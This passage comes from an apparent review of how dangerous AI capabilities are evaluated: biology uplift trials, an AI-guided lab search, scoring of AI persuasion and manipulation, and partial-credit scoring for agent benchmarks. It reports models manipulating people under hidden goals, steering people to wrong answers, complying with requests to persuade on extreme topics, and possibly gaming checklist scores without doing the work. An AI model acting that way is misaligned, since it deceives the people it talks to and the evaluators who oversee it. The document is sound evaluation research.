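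The two trials had opposite problems. In the Los Alamos trial, 60% of the internet group eventually finished the task, while under 7% finished the core sequence in the larger trial. Ideally, novices would be able to do the task with AI but not without it, but it is hard to know whether a task meets this standard before running the trial. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend collecting detailed records of where people go wrong instead of pursuing statistical significance. The later work on the notebooks supports the value of such records, though only comparing outcomes can show how much AI helps.

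In their early sessions, they also found that a version of ChatGPT with video and audio kept giving instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. A written test would probably miss this problem.

### Why did tests on a screen suggest a larger effect?

Zhang and colleagues gave novices models of roughly the same generation as those in the large trial to use on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. Novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about 3.4-fold. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies. On VCT, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, compared with 22% for the experts.

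The two studies involved different people and different tasks, so the gap between 3.4 and 1.4 doesn't measure how much an on-screen test exaggerates. A virology design exercise suggests how the gap could arise. Everyone received the key research paper at the start, and novices with AI scored 53% while those without it scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues think the paper removed the need to search for information, which may be where AI helps most. People in the laboratory trial could also find a lot without AI, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

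Specialists also expected the laboratory effect to be larger than it was. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute, reports 77 people's predictions of the large trial's result. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core sequence. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off with 30% and 40%. The groups of forecasters were small and this is one result, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

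The virologists expected AI to have a smaller advantage over the internet than the superforecasters did. Their larger mistake was about how well beginners would manage in a laboratory at all. This is a reason to be cautious about expert-graded protocols, because an expert judging whether a novice could follow a plan is making a similar prediction.

After learning the result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of an AI group would finish if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if someone repeated it in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected, and wonder whether laboratory results will do the same.

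### Do novices hide what the models can do?

METR objects that a trial like this may underestimate AI, because the results depend on the users' skill as well as the model's ability. Many people are slow to learn how to get good help from a model. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although pictures of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the problem. Some participants hardly used the models at all.

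The results of Zhang and colleagues support this objection. On most of their tests, models working alone did better than novices using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. The novices beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, but a few of them had found its questions online.

One reply is that heavier use of the models did not predict success at cell culture, whether Hong and colleagues measured use by the amount of text exchanged or the number of images uploaded. This is weak evidence, because the estimates are imprecise and people who are struggling may ask more questions. A better reply is that the trial set out to measure the danger from untrained people using chatbots, so its result should include the effects of their clumsy use.

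The objection still holds for an evaluator who wants to know the worst that AI could do. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk, or of what people could do with better tools built around the models. A determined person may have more than eight weeks. A developer could also build a scaffold that asks for photographs and checks each order of materials without the user having to think of either step. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models handle badly written prompts much better, so the same participants would probably get better advice today.

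It is also unsafe to assume that inexperience will stop people regardless of the advice they get. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, because more than half of the internet group learned to keep human cells alive, which experts had expected to be hard without a teacher.

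### A search with a laboratory measurement inside the loop

Evaluators can have professionals carry out whatever the model proposes, so that the result doesn't depend on a novice's skill. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes such an experiment with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio. The task was to improve Gibson assembly, a standard way of joining pieces of DNA. Scientists put the joined DNA into bacteria, and the number of colonies that grow shows how well the reaction worked.

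In each round, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations on the method. Scientists carried them out and counted the colonies, and the best results went into the prompt for the next round. The prompt otherwise stayed the same, and nobody gave the model scientific advice. The search ran for five rounds and tested 44 reactions.

OpenAI chose this reaction partly because its ingredients are known and controlled, its success is measured by a single number, and each cycle takes only one or two days. The standard method already worked, so each variation could be compared with a baseline that produced colonies, without waiting for a rare first success. The materials were also harmless, so the scientists could measure the real product.

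Even with these advantages, the search was noisy. The scientists measured each reaction only once during the five rounds, and when they retested the best eight more thoroughly, many improvements shrank. Some variations gave erratic results, so a single lucky count could send a family of similar reactions into the next round. The best variation confirmed by the retest came from the fifth round and improved on the standard method 2.6-fold.

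OpenAI reports a 79-fold improvement overall, but most of that came from outside the five-round search. In a single round, GPT-5 also proposed 13 changes to the separate step of getting DNA into the bacteria, and the best of these produced a 36-fold gain. The experiment shows that a laboratory measurement can guide a search, but it is weaker evidence that repeated feedback produces large gains.

This search also differed from a search for dangerous capabilities because it varied the laboratory method and kept the model and basic prompt fixed. An evaluator comparing configurations would have to repeat the whole experiment for each one. At one or two days per round, running fifteen configurations one after another would take 75 to 150 days. The comparison could be worth making, because OpenAI believes its fixed prompt kept GPT-5 exploring new ideas when it should have been refining the best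 ones.

Automation could shorten the wait. A robot repeated one of the improved methods and measured a 2.1-fold gain, close to the 2.4-fold gain people had measured, although it produced only about a tenth as many colonies. The lower count may not matter, because a search needs only the gain over the baseline. But one improved method is too few to show that the robot would rank others correctly. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan experiments and operate the instruments. People still restocked the laboratory and fixed some of its failures, and its demonstrations did not involve growing cells.

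In most dangerous tasks, evaluators have far less to measure. They can't make the dangerous product, so they need a harmless substitute and a good argument that the two behave alike. Living cells take longer and are harder to control than a reaction with known ingredients. In the 2025 trial, the median time to complete cell culture was 31 days with AI and 45 without it. Gibson assembly gave a colony count within two days, but 144 of the 153 participants in the 2025 trial scored zero on the core sequence after working for up to eight weeks.

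## How can persuasion be scored without persuading people?

Persuasion succeeds when it changes what somebody believes or does. An evaluator worried about fraud wants to know whether people would hand over money after talking to a chatbot, and one worried about elections wants to know whether they would vote differently. These outcomes can't be checked by running code, as a software exploit can, or by counting colonies, as in a biology experiment.

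Whether an argument persuades depends on the listener as well as the AI system, since the same argument can win over one person and annoy another. The effect also fades. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems argued for UK policies in text conversations. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had chatted about something neutral. Among those who answered again five to ten months later, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A transcript of the conversation would not show how long the listener kept the new opinion.

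Evaluators use five main proxy scores instead.

| Proxy score | Cost of one trial | Could it run inside a search? | Link to lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's rating of persuasiveness | One model call | Yes | None shown |
| Belief of a simulated listener | Several model calls | Yes | None shown, and a weak link to immediate change |
| Count of persuasion attempts | Several model calls | Yes, but it measures willingness | None shown |
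| Survey straight after a conversation | About £3 per person | Only for large differences | Part of the effect lasts for months |
| Small real choice, such as a donation | About £3 plus the money at stake | Only for large differences | No detectable effect on a later donation |

### Ratings and simulated listeners

Judges agree moderately well with people about which of two texts is more persuasive. *MA²P* (2026), which describes a system that helps models plan persuasive conversations, reports a weighted kappa of 0.55 between a judge's preferences and those of two human raters, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The raters were comparing texts, though, and nobody measured whether their own beliefs had changed.

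Testing a model on a simulated listener seems closer to measuring real persuasion. One model plays a person with an opinion, another tries to change that opinion, and the score is the change in the first model's stated belief. Researchers already train models to persuade such listeners. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes how reinforcement learning made a small Llama model better at persuading one simulated listener. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), the persuader earns a reward after every turn for the change in the listener's belief, which gives a search more feedback than a single score at the end. In both cases, the gains carried over to listener models not used in training.

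That is weaker evidence than it seems, because different models tend to make the same mistakes about people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. Only one reply in each pair had earned this mark. Eight models played the original poster and judged each reply separately. Their agreement with the real posters, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, and they agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters.

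Half of the replies had worked, so a listener that accepted replies at random would have a precision of 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted most of them, and its error rates imply a precision of 53%. GLM-4.7 was much harder to persuade, but its precision was only 59%. The true figures could be somewhat better, because a missing mark doesn't prove that a reply had no effect. The poster may never have read it.

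The pattern of errors matters more for a search. Replies with new content did better with people, but replies that stayed close to the original post did better with models. Replies that used words such as "we" and "our" also did worse with models, though those words made no reliable difference to people. A search against a simulated listener would therefore tend to favour arguments that repeat the listener's own terms, and testing the winning argument on a second model would probably not expose the problem.

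Realistic survey answers don't guarantee accurate estimates of persuasion either. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compares simulated and real responses to messages about climate change. The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points out of 100, close to the 23 points for a simple regression on demographic data. But their estimates of how much a message changed people's beliefs were off by 6.5 to 12.5 points, compared with 3 for the regression. The regression was more accurate even though it had no information about which message anyone had seen, so its estimates couldn't distinguish persuasive messages from unpersuasive ones.

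A simulated listener can also be too hard to persuade. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 failed to persuade a rational bot but succeeded with human targets. One suggested reason is that people cooperate more in conversation and may volunteer what they care about. Evaluators who relied on the bot would have missed o3's ability to persuade people.

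### Ability and willingness

Changing the automated test can change which model looks most persuasive. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compared nine published scoring methods on the same fifteen models. Among the eight methods that gave stable results, the average correlation between two methods' rankings was 0.25, and it was zero when only the five frontier models were included.

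Refusals can lower a model's persuasion score. In one test, models had to convince a simulated listener of a false claim. GPT-5.6-Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs instead of arguing for it, so it scored low. When it did argue for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. Its low score reflected reluctance to deceive, but an evaluator could easily have mistaken this for a lack of skill.

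Some researchers deliberately measure willingness to persuade. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) asked models to argue for 600 statements, from harmless facts to plainly harmful acts, in conversations with a simulated listener. Another model then classified whether each message was an attempt to persuade. The researchers argue that a failed attempt still matters because it might work on somebody else. Many models attempted to persuade on harmful topics. In a February 2026 update, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, the same group found that newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

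This count is useful for testing safeguards, but it is a poor search objective for persuasive ability because a clumsy persuader that always tries scores as high as a skilled one.

### What does it cost to ask people?

A survey straight after the conversation at least measures a change in a real person. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared two groups of persuaders using 1,081 conversations for one and 1,396 for the other. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was about ±1.7 points. Comparing fifteen configurations with similar precision would take around 18,000 conversations. If each lasted 15 minutes and participants earned £12 an hour, the rate the researchers paid their least experienced persuaders, paying the participants would cost £54,000.

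That is cheaper than the expert grading in the earlier example, and hundreds of people can take part at once. A search for large improvements could therefore use real listeners. But halving the margin of error takes four times as many people, and many useful changes to a configuration improve the result by less than a point. A model that predicts people's reactions can score far more candidates.

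### A learned score, tested on people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues built such a predictor in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement, talked to a model for two to ten turns, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training and its persuasion strategy. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

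In the third experiment, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and an older version of GPT-4o by 8.6. Across the experiments, models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

The team trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. This is a reward model, a model trained to score outputs. Every turn was a small search in which the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies (20 in the last experiment) and the listener saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. To test whether the selected replies were more persuasive, the team had new participants rate their opinions before and after talking to the system.

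For the open Llama models, selection added 2.3 points. It raised the smallest model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. For commercial models, it made no difference in the second experiment (−0.1 points) and added 0.8 points in the third. The chosen replies had the highest predicted effect every time, so nobody could have told from the predictions alone that selection had failed. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies were too similar for selection to help much.

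Selecting responses with a reward model that scored only persuasion reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points among the Llama models. The instruction to use facts reduced accuracy more. Under it, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The team also estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination, but that 30% of their claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16%.

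Falsehood itself does not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More persuasive systems made more claims of every kind, and accuracy apparently fell as the number of claims rose. Participants would not have alerted an evaluator to the inaccuracy, because in the 2026 experiments the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with their sense that their partner had lied.

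The survey is itself a proxy for lasting change. One month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. That follow-up came before the reward model tests, so it cannot show whether the extra points from selection also lasted.

### Opinions and actions

A program can count the factual claims in a transcript, and the count closely tracks average opinion change, but this method fails when the outcome is an action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 UK adults to support one of eight real petitions. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

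The same experiment compared eight strategies. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. A strategy that combined all the others increased them the most, by 23.7 points. A search scored by opinion surveys could therefore have kept the strategy that was worst at getting people to act.

Across the eight strategies, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.18. In the first experiment, it was 0.05, but that experiment had only 15 combinations of model and prompt, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, which includes a moderate link. A plausible reason for the weak correlations is that opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

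Real choices cost little more to collect than survey answers. In the last of the 2026 experiments on expert persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who talked to professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither group showed a detectable effect on a new donation. A lasting effect matters less for fraud, which needs only one payment, than for a political campaign, which has to influence people until they vote.

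### Google DeepMind's manipulation tests

AI companies have begun to use human experiments in decisions about releasing models. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses or undermines a person's ability to reason. Their nine studies covered public policy, investments and health supplements.

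Two groups talked to the model, which had a hidden goal, such as steering them towards a riskier fund. For one of these groups, the model also had instructions to use manipulative tactics. A third group read one-sided information cards instead. Afterwards, participants gave their views again and made small choices, such as whether to sign a petition or give up part of a bonus.

The model had the largest advantage over the cards in finance and the smallest in health. On public policy, it made people more willing to sign a petition but had no significant effect on donations. In the health task, people who talked to the model when it had no manipulative instructions were less likely to strengthen their existing view than people who read the cards. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US on most measures.

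The study also tested whether the number of manipulative tactics predicts success. A judge found such tactics in 30% of the model's policy messages when its instructions called for them and in 9% otherwise, but no policy outcome differed significantly between the two conditions. Appeals to guilt and fear correlated with less change in belief, while attacks on other groups correlated with more. These correlations don't establish cause, since the model may have used guilt when a listener was already resisting. Even so, a search that maximized the number of tactics could easily have made the model less persuasive.

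Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the model manipulated people more effectively than the non-AI baseline but showed no significant gain over earlier models. It stayed below the company's alert threshold for manipulation, which supported the decision to release it. The company calls this part of its assessment exploratory. The published experiments compared two kinds of instruction and did not search for the most effective configuration. In the 2025 political experiments, the best combinations were an estimated 69% more persuasive than the average one, so testing only two kinds of instruction could greatly underestimate how persuasive a model can be.

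### Can harmless topics stand in for harmful ones?

Evaluators can't close this gap by trying to talk people into real harm. Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds, supplements and charities in their studies because causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible, and they told participants the truth afterwards. Even studies on ordinary topics can raise ethical concerns. Kowal and colleagues cite severe ones about a persuasion study that researchers ran on ChangeMyView without telling its users.

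The usual answer is that persuading people about harmless topics takes the same skills as persuading them about dangerous ones. A quiz, for example, lets researchers study deception without leaving anyone with a dangerous belief. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), persuaders tried to steer people taking a quiz towards right or wrong answers. People followed the AI's suggestion 68% of the time and a human persuader's 60%, and the AI was also better at steering them towards wrong answers.

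The comparison of automated methods gives this reply some support. Rankings on the false-claim test initially had an average correlation of −0.26 with rankings on the other tests. When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only the paragraphs in which a model argued for the claim, the correlation rose to 0.38. Part of the apparent difference between honest persuasion and deception therefore came from models' willingness to argue for false claims, and a harmless task can reveal skills that a model would refuse to use on a harmful one.

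But 0.38 is a modest correlation, and it comes from simulated listeners. Akbulut and colleagues tested real people and found that results in one domain did not reliably predict results in another, even though all the tasks were harmless. Participants in the donation and investment tasks could also lose a few pounds at most, so their choices are weak evidence of how many would hand over their savings.

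## How can partial progress be turned into a score?

A search that counts only complete successes has no basis for ranking configurations when every trial fails, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did on the Zero Energy network. If a configuration succeeds 1% of the time, there is an 82% chance that twenty runs will all fail, and the search will then give it the same score as a configuration that can never succeed. Partial credit can separate the two by scoring how far each failed run got.

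The best evidence that scoring partial progress helps comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by comparing the scores of its attempts, much as a search compares configurations. *SpeechGym* (2026), which deals with voice assistants, gives an example in which four failed attempts all score 0, so training cannot favor any of them. If each successful use of a tool adds 0.1 and each failed use subtracts 0.1, the same attempts might score 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10.

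Partial credit matters less when success is common. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a score based only on success was enough to train a model on mazes, which it could often solve from the start. The same score gave little useful signal on two harder puzzles, where the model almost never succeeded at first.

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to carry out long command-line tasks. Training with a success-only score raised the share of separate test tasks it solved from 43.8% to 47.2%. A later run scored each attempt by the number of automatic checks it passed, and the share rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. The later run also used different training tasks and a better starting model, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from partial credit.

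### Ways to give credit

Let K be the number of milestones in a task, and let x_j be 1 if a run passes milestone j and 0 if it doesn't. The simplest score is the share of milestones passed:

share = (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_K) / K

*The Agent's First Day* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks, averages this share over all its tasks. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) applies a similar count to capture-the-flag tasks, with milestones taken from published solutions.

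Yang and colleagues divided the number of checks passed by 20 for every task, rather than by the number of checks in that task. An attempt that passes 10 of 20 checks on a hard task scores 0.5, and one that passes 2 of 4 on an easy task scores 0.1. Both attempts passed half their checks, but the first probably took more work. This scoring makes sense only if each check represents a similar amount of work, which they tried to arrange but could not guarantee.

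A weighted checklist lets the evaluator make some milestones count for more:

weighted score = (w_1·x_1 + … + w_K·x_K) / (w_1 + … + w_K)

*TheAgentCompany* (2024), another workplace benchmark, gives each milestone a number of points and reserves half the score for finishing:

score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the run passes everything, otherwise 0)

When the milestones form a sequence, an evaluator can count only the furthest one:

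furthest stage = (largest j for which x_j = 1) / K

A run that passes the first, second and fifth of six milestones scores 0.50 if the score is the share of milestones passed, and 0.83 if it is based on the furthest milestone reached. Scoring by the furthest milestone avoids penalizing a run for skipping a step it didn't need, but a single false positive on a late milestone can raise the score a lot.

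The other main construction is a rubric tree, which splits a task into branches and each branch into separate items. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CAP*, use one to grade AI systems that operate a web browser. Their benchmark has 420 tasks across 108 real websites, such as comparing laptops at several shops. A language model writes the tree for each task and marks some items as critical, meaning that the rest of the branch is worthless without them. The score of a branch v then follows a "gate-then-average" rule:

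- s(v) = 0 if any critical item under v scores below 1
- s(v) = the average of the non-critical items if every critical item scores 1
- s(v) = 1 if every critical item scores 1 and there are no others

Suppose one branch asks for a particular laptop's price, rating and delivery date, and finding the right laptop is critical. A system that looks up the wrong laptop scores zero on that branch, even if it copies all three details correctly. The same rule then combines the branch scores into a score for the whole task.

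*PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for editing PowerPoint slides, traces this rule to an earlier benchmark, Mind2Web 2, and objects that the rule often gives no credit for real progress. For example, one system added a missing circle to a diagram but put it in the wrong place, and the rule would have scored the attempt zero. *PPT-Eval* therefore uses a softer version, in which critical items still count most but failing one doesn't remove the credit for everything else.

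### The configuration that never succeeds

Partial credit can also lead a search to the wrong configuration. Suppose a task has six milestones. Configuration A always passes only the first four, while configuration B passes all six in 30% of runs and none in the rest. The average share of milestones passed is 0.67 for A and 0.30 for B, so a search that maximizes this average will keep A, which never completes the task.

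The table shows how other rules rank them.

| Scoring rule | A | B | Winner | What the rule gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of milestones | 0.67 | 0.30 | A | Whether any run finishes |
| Average furthest stage | 0.67 | 0.30 | A | Whether any run finishes |
| Half for points, half for finishing | 0.33 | 0.30 | A | Some detail about failed runs |
| Gate on the first milestone | 0.60 | 0.30 | A | Progress by runs that miss the first milestone |
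| Gate on the sixth milestone | 0 | 0.30 | B | Progress by runs that miss the sixth milestone |
| Full success only | 0 | 0.30 | B | All progress in failed runs |
| Best of five runs, by share | 0.67 | 0.83 on average | B | How reliable the configuration is |
| Success rate, with share to break ties | 0 | 0.30 | B | Progress, unless success rates are equal |

The half-and-half rule from *TheAgentCompany* almost puts B ahead of A. If finishing is worth a fraction b of the score, A gets (1 − b) × 0.67 and B gets 0.30, so B wins only when b is above 0.55. Weighting the last milestone more heavily can put B ahead, but only if that milestone has much more weight than the others. If the first five milestones each have weight 1 and the sixth has weight w, A scores 4/(5 + w), which falls below 0.30 only when w is more than about 8.3.

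Gating works only if the evaluator chooses the right milestone as critical. A scores zero if that milestone is the sixth, but if it is only the first, A passes three of the other five and wins by 0.60 to 0.30.

B matters more to an evaluator who wants to know the worst a system could do. An attacker who can retry without penalty would succeed at least once in ten attempts 97% of the time with B, and never with A. But A may still be worth developing, because it would succeed every time if one change to its tools got it past the fifth and sixth milestones. A search that counts only full successes would give A the same score as a configuration that does nothing, and would probably drop it.

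Breaking ties with partial credit is a sensible compromise. *Learning from Viable Failure Prefixes* (2026) does something similar in training. It uses partial credit only where comparable attempts ended with the same result, and gives it less influence as full successes become more common. Tie-breaking still needs enough runs. With five runs each, B has a 17% chance of never succeeding, and the tie-break would then select A.

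The example is extreme, but real systems can produce the same conflict. In the AI Security Institute's test on The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three of ten attempts. A model that stopped at step 23 every time would have had a higher average but finished none.

Xu and colleagues tested two browser agents that ranked in opposite orders on partial credit and full completion. Perplexity's Comet earned 48% of the available partial credit and fully completed 6% of tasks, while Manus earned 23% and completed 8%. The test used 198 tasks, so the difference in completions is only about four tasks and could easily be luck. The reversal happened under gate-then-average scoring, so gating doesn't guarantee that partial credit and full completion will rank agents the same way.

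Xu and colleagues consider partial credit more informative than full completion. Graduate students given an hour per task fully completed only 10% of the tasks, typically because they left out one required detail in a long piece of work. This is a good argument for partial credit when full success includes minor requirements such as the format of the answer, since a search for dangerous capabilities shouldn't dismiss a working attack because the report was badly formatted. A better solution is to define full success by the harm alone.

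Partial credit can also depend more on the grader than full passes do. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, failing a mandatory item sets the whole score to zero, while other items can earn partial credit. On tasks with several rounds of conversation, Anthropic's Opus had the highest average credit under one judge, but Google's Gemini led under another, 0.571 to 0.566. Opus had the most full passes under both judges. None of these differences was large enough to be conclusive.

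### A checklist tied to evidence

Writing a good checklist for every task takes expert time, so evaluators would like a language model to write them. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, tested one way to make model-written checklists trustworthy. They used SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks that measures whether written instructions, called skills, help an AI system. Each task already had a program that passes or fails the final result.

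People first wrote general rules for what a checklist item should look like. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then followed these rules to write 713 items, 4 to 15 per task. It saw each task's instructions and grading program, but no attempts or model solution. Every item had to quote the task instructions word for word. Existing automatic tests covered 82% of the items, new programs could have checked another 15%, and only 3% required judgment.

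A second model, GPT-5.4-mini, read the record of each attempt and marked every item yes, no or "abstain" if the record didn't contain enough evidence. It could count tool outputs and file contents as evidence, but not the system's own claims. The score leaves out the abstentions:

checklist score = items marked yes / (items marked yes + items marked no)

Qin and colleagues also report a version of the checklist score that adds the official result as one more item. In one failed attempt, the record supported all nine items but the saved file did not pass the grading program, so the checklist score was 9/9 and the version with the official result was 9/10. In the six-milestone example, this correction would lower A's score only from 4/6 to 4/7, or 0.57, and A would still beat B.

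Five people assessed 96 attempts at 12 of the tasks to test how well the scores matched human opinion. When they compared two attempts at the same task, the checklist agreed with their preference 73% of the time, compared with 69% for TICK, an earlier method of generating checklists, and 61% for a judge that gave each attempt a single overall mark. Checklist scores had a correlation of 0.38 with people's ratings of progress, while the single overall mark had a correlation of 0.22. These figures are modest, and with only 12 tasks the correlation of 0.38 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.63.

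The checklist was also somewhat better at predicting the official result. When one passing and one failing attempt were picked at random, the checklist gave the passing one a higher score about 69% of the time, compared with 62% for the single mark. The confidence interval for the improvement just includes zero.

Several further tests examined which constraints mattered:

- **Items specific to the task.** The same five general questions for every task predicted the official result no better than a single overall mark (61%).
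- **Permission to abstain.** Counting every abstention as a failure widened the gap between passing and failing attempts from 0.34 to 0.45. Qin and colleagues rejected this apparent improvement because it treats missing evidence as evidence of failure.
- **Verdicts based on evidence.** When the researchers replaced the decisive evidence for an item with something plausible but wrong, the judge withdrew its "yes" 78% of the time. In the other 22% of cases it still gave credit.
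- **The official result.** Using it almost tripled the gap between passing and failing attempts, from 0.12 to 0.34. This is partly circular, because the official result is also what defines the two groups.

The study did not remove the word-for-word quotations on their own, so it can't show how much they contributed.

A search would benefit most from a score that distinguishes between failed attempts, and the checklist score often did. In 879 pairs of attempts, the system failed both with and without a skill. The skill raised the checklist score by more than 0.10 in 21% of these pairs and lowered it by more than 0.10 in 19%. Scoring the same attempt again typically changed its score by much less than 0.10.

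The method is less useful when the record reveals little. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, the judge abstained on 42% of items, and the successful and unsuccessful attempts got the same score in 58 of 74 pairs. Qin and colleagues warn against using their score as a training target without further study, because a system could learn to produce records that satisfy the items without doing the work. The same warning applies to a search that selects configurations by this score.

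### Expert checkpoints and three judges

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests defence by having an AI system examine a copy of a computer's disk after an attack and write reports on what happened and how to repair the damage. No program can grade such reports directly, so security experts wrote a checklist of 280 checkpoints across ten simulated attacks.

Each checkpoint can earn up to three points for detection (finding the problem, supporting it with evidence and identifying its cause) and two for planning (proposing a correct repair and a complete one). For each of these, the score on one attack is:

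score = average over checkpoints of (points earned / maximum points)

Three models from different companies grade every checkpoint, and the benchmark uses the average of their marks. Each pair gave identical marks on 72% to 75% of checkpoints. They differed mainly in strictness, which affected all the tested systems about equally, and none noticeably favoured models from its own company.

Wang and colleagues also had a security expert grade ten reports on each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' marks. The expert and the judges differed by an average of 0.15 points, and the judges were slightly stricter. The agreement is strong, but it comes from one expert applying an existing marking scheme, so it doesn't show whether other experts would have chosen the same checkpoints.

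No model found and repaired everything in any of the ten attacks, so scoring only complete success would have given every model zero. Checkpoint scores varied widely. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best averages, 79% for detection and 66% for planning, while GPT-5.5 scored 71% and 36%. A single combined score would have hidden how much of GPT-5.5's weakness was in planning.

Wang and colleagues also used the checkpoints to measure the effect of changing a configuration. They gave the models a general procedure based on how experts investigate incidents, with no answers to the test cases. On one attack, GPT-5.4's planning score rose from 26% to 83%. But on another, GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 percentage points, a drop that an average across attacks could hide. The score may have fallen because the model stopped looking once it had covered the categories in the procedure.

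### When milestones become targets

Some milestones are easy to pass and contribute little to success. In early experiments with a smaller model, Yang and colleagues found that rewarding the number of checks passed encouraged the model to make increasingly long attempts just to pass more checks. In the main run, which used a larger model, attempts did not lengthen in the same way. Their main defence was to remove bad tasks beforehand. In one stage of the audit, a language model rejected 5,847 of 15,000 tasks for reasons such as hidden requirements, shortcuts or checks too weak to show that the goal had been met.

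Even useful milestones can mislead if too many of them are of one kind. In SecRespond, 30% to 40% of the attackers' actions set off alerts, and the rest left only silent traces on the disk. Models were good at following the alerts and much worse at searching for silent traces. A checklist made up mostly of problems that set off alerts would have given the models higher scores, and in a search using that checklist, getting better at finding silent traces would have raised the score only a little.

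The opposite error occurs when a system succeeds by a route that the evaluator didn't expect. The milestones in the capture-the-flag benchmark from *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* follow the single known solution to each task, so a system that found another solution would miss some of them. The laboratory trial showed that people can also meet the final criterion without passing an intermediate one.

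CAP deliberately fails runs that take certain shortcuts, such as guessing an answer or going straight to a page by its URL, because it tests how well systems operate websites. An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities should usually instead give full credit to any run that reaches the true outcome, even if it skipped steps. Qin and colleagues partly do this. When an attempt passes the official program, they mark every item that the program covers as satisfied.

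People also disagree about what counts as progress. In the checklist study, their overall ratings of progress agreed only moderately (0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed on all 12 checklist items that two people checked, but that is a very small sample. They rated attempts that officially failed 7.9 out of 10 on average, close to the 8.9 for attempts that passed, because the records often didn't show what was wrong with the final file.

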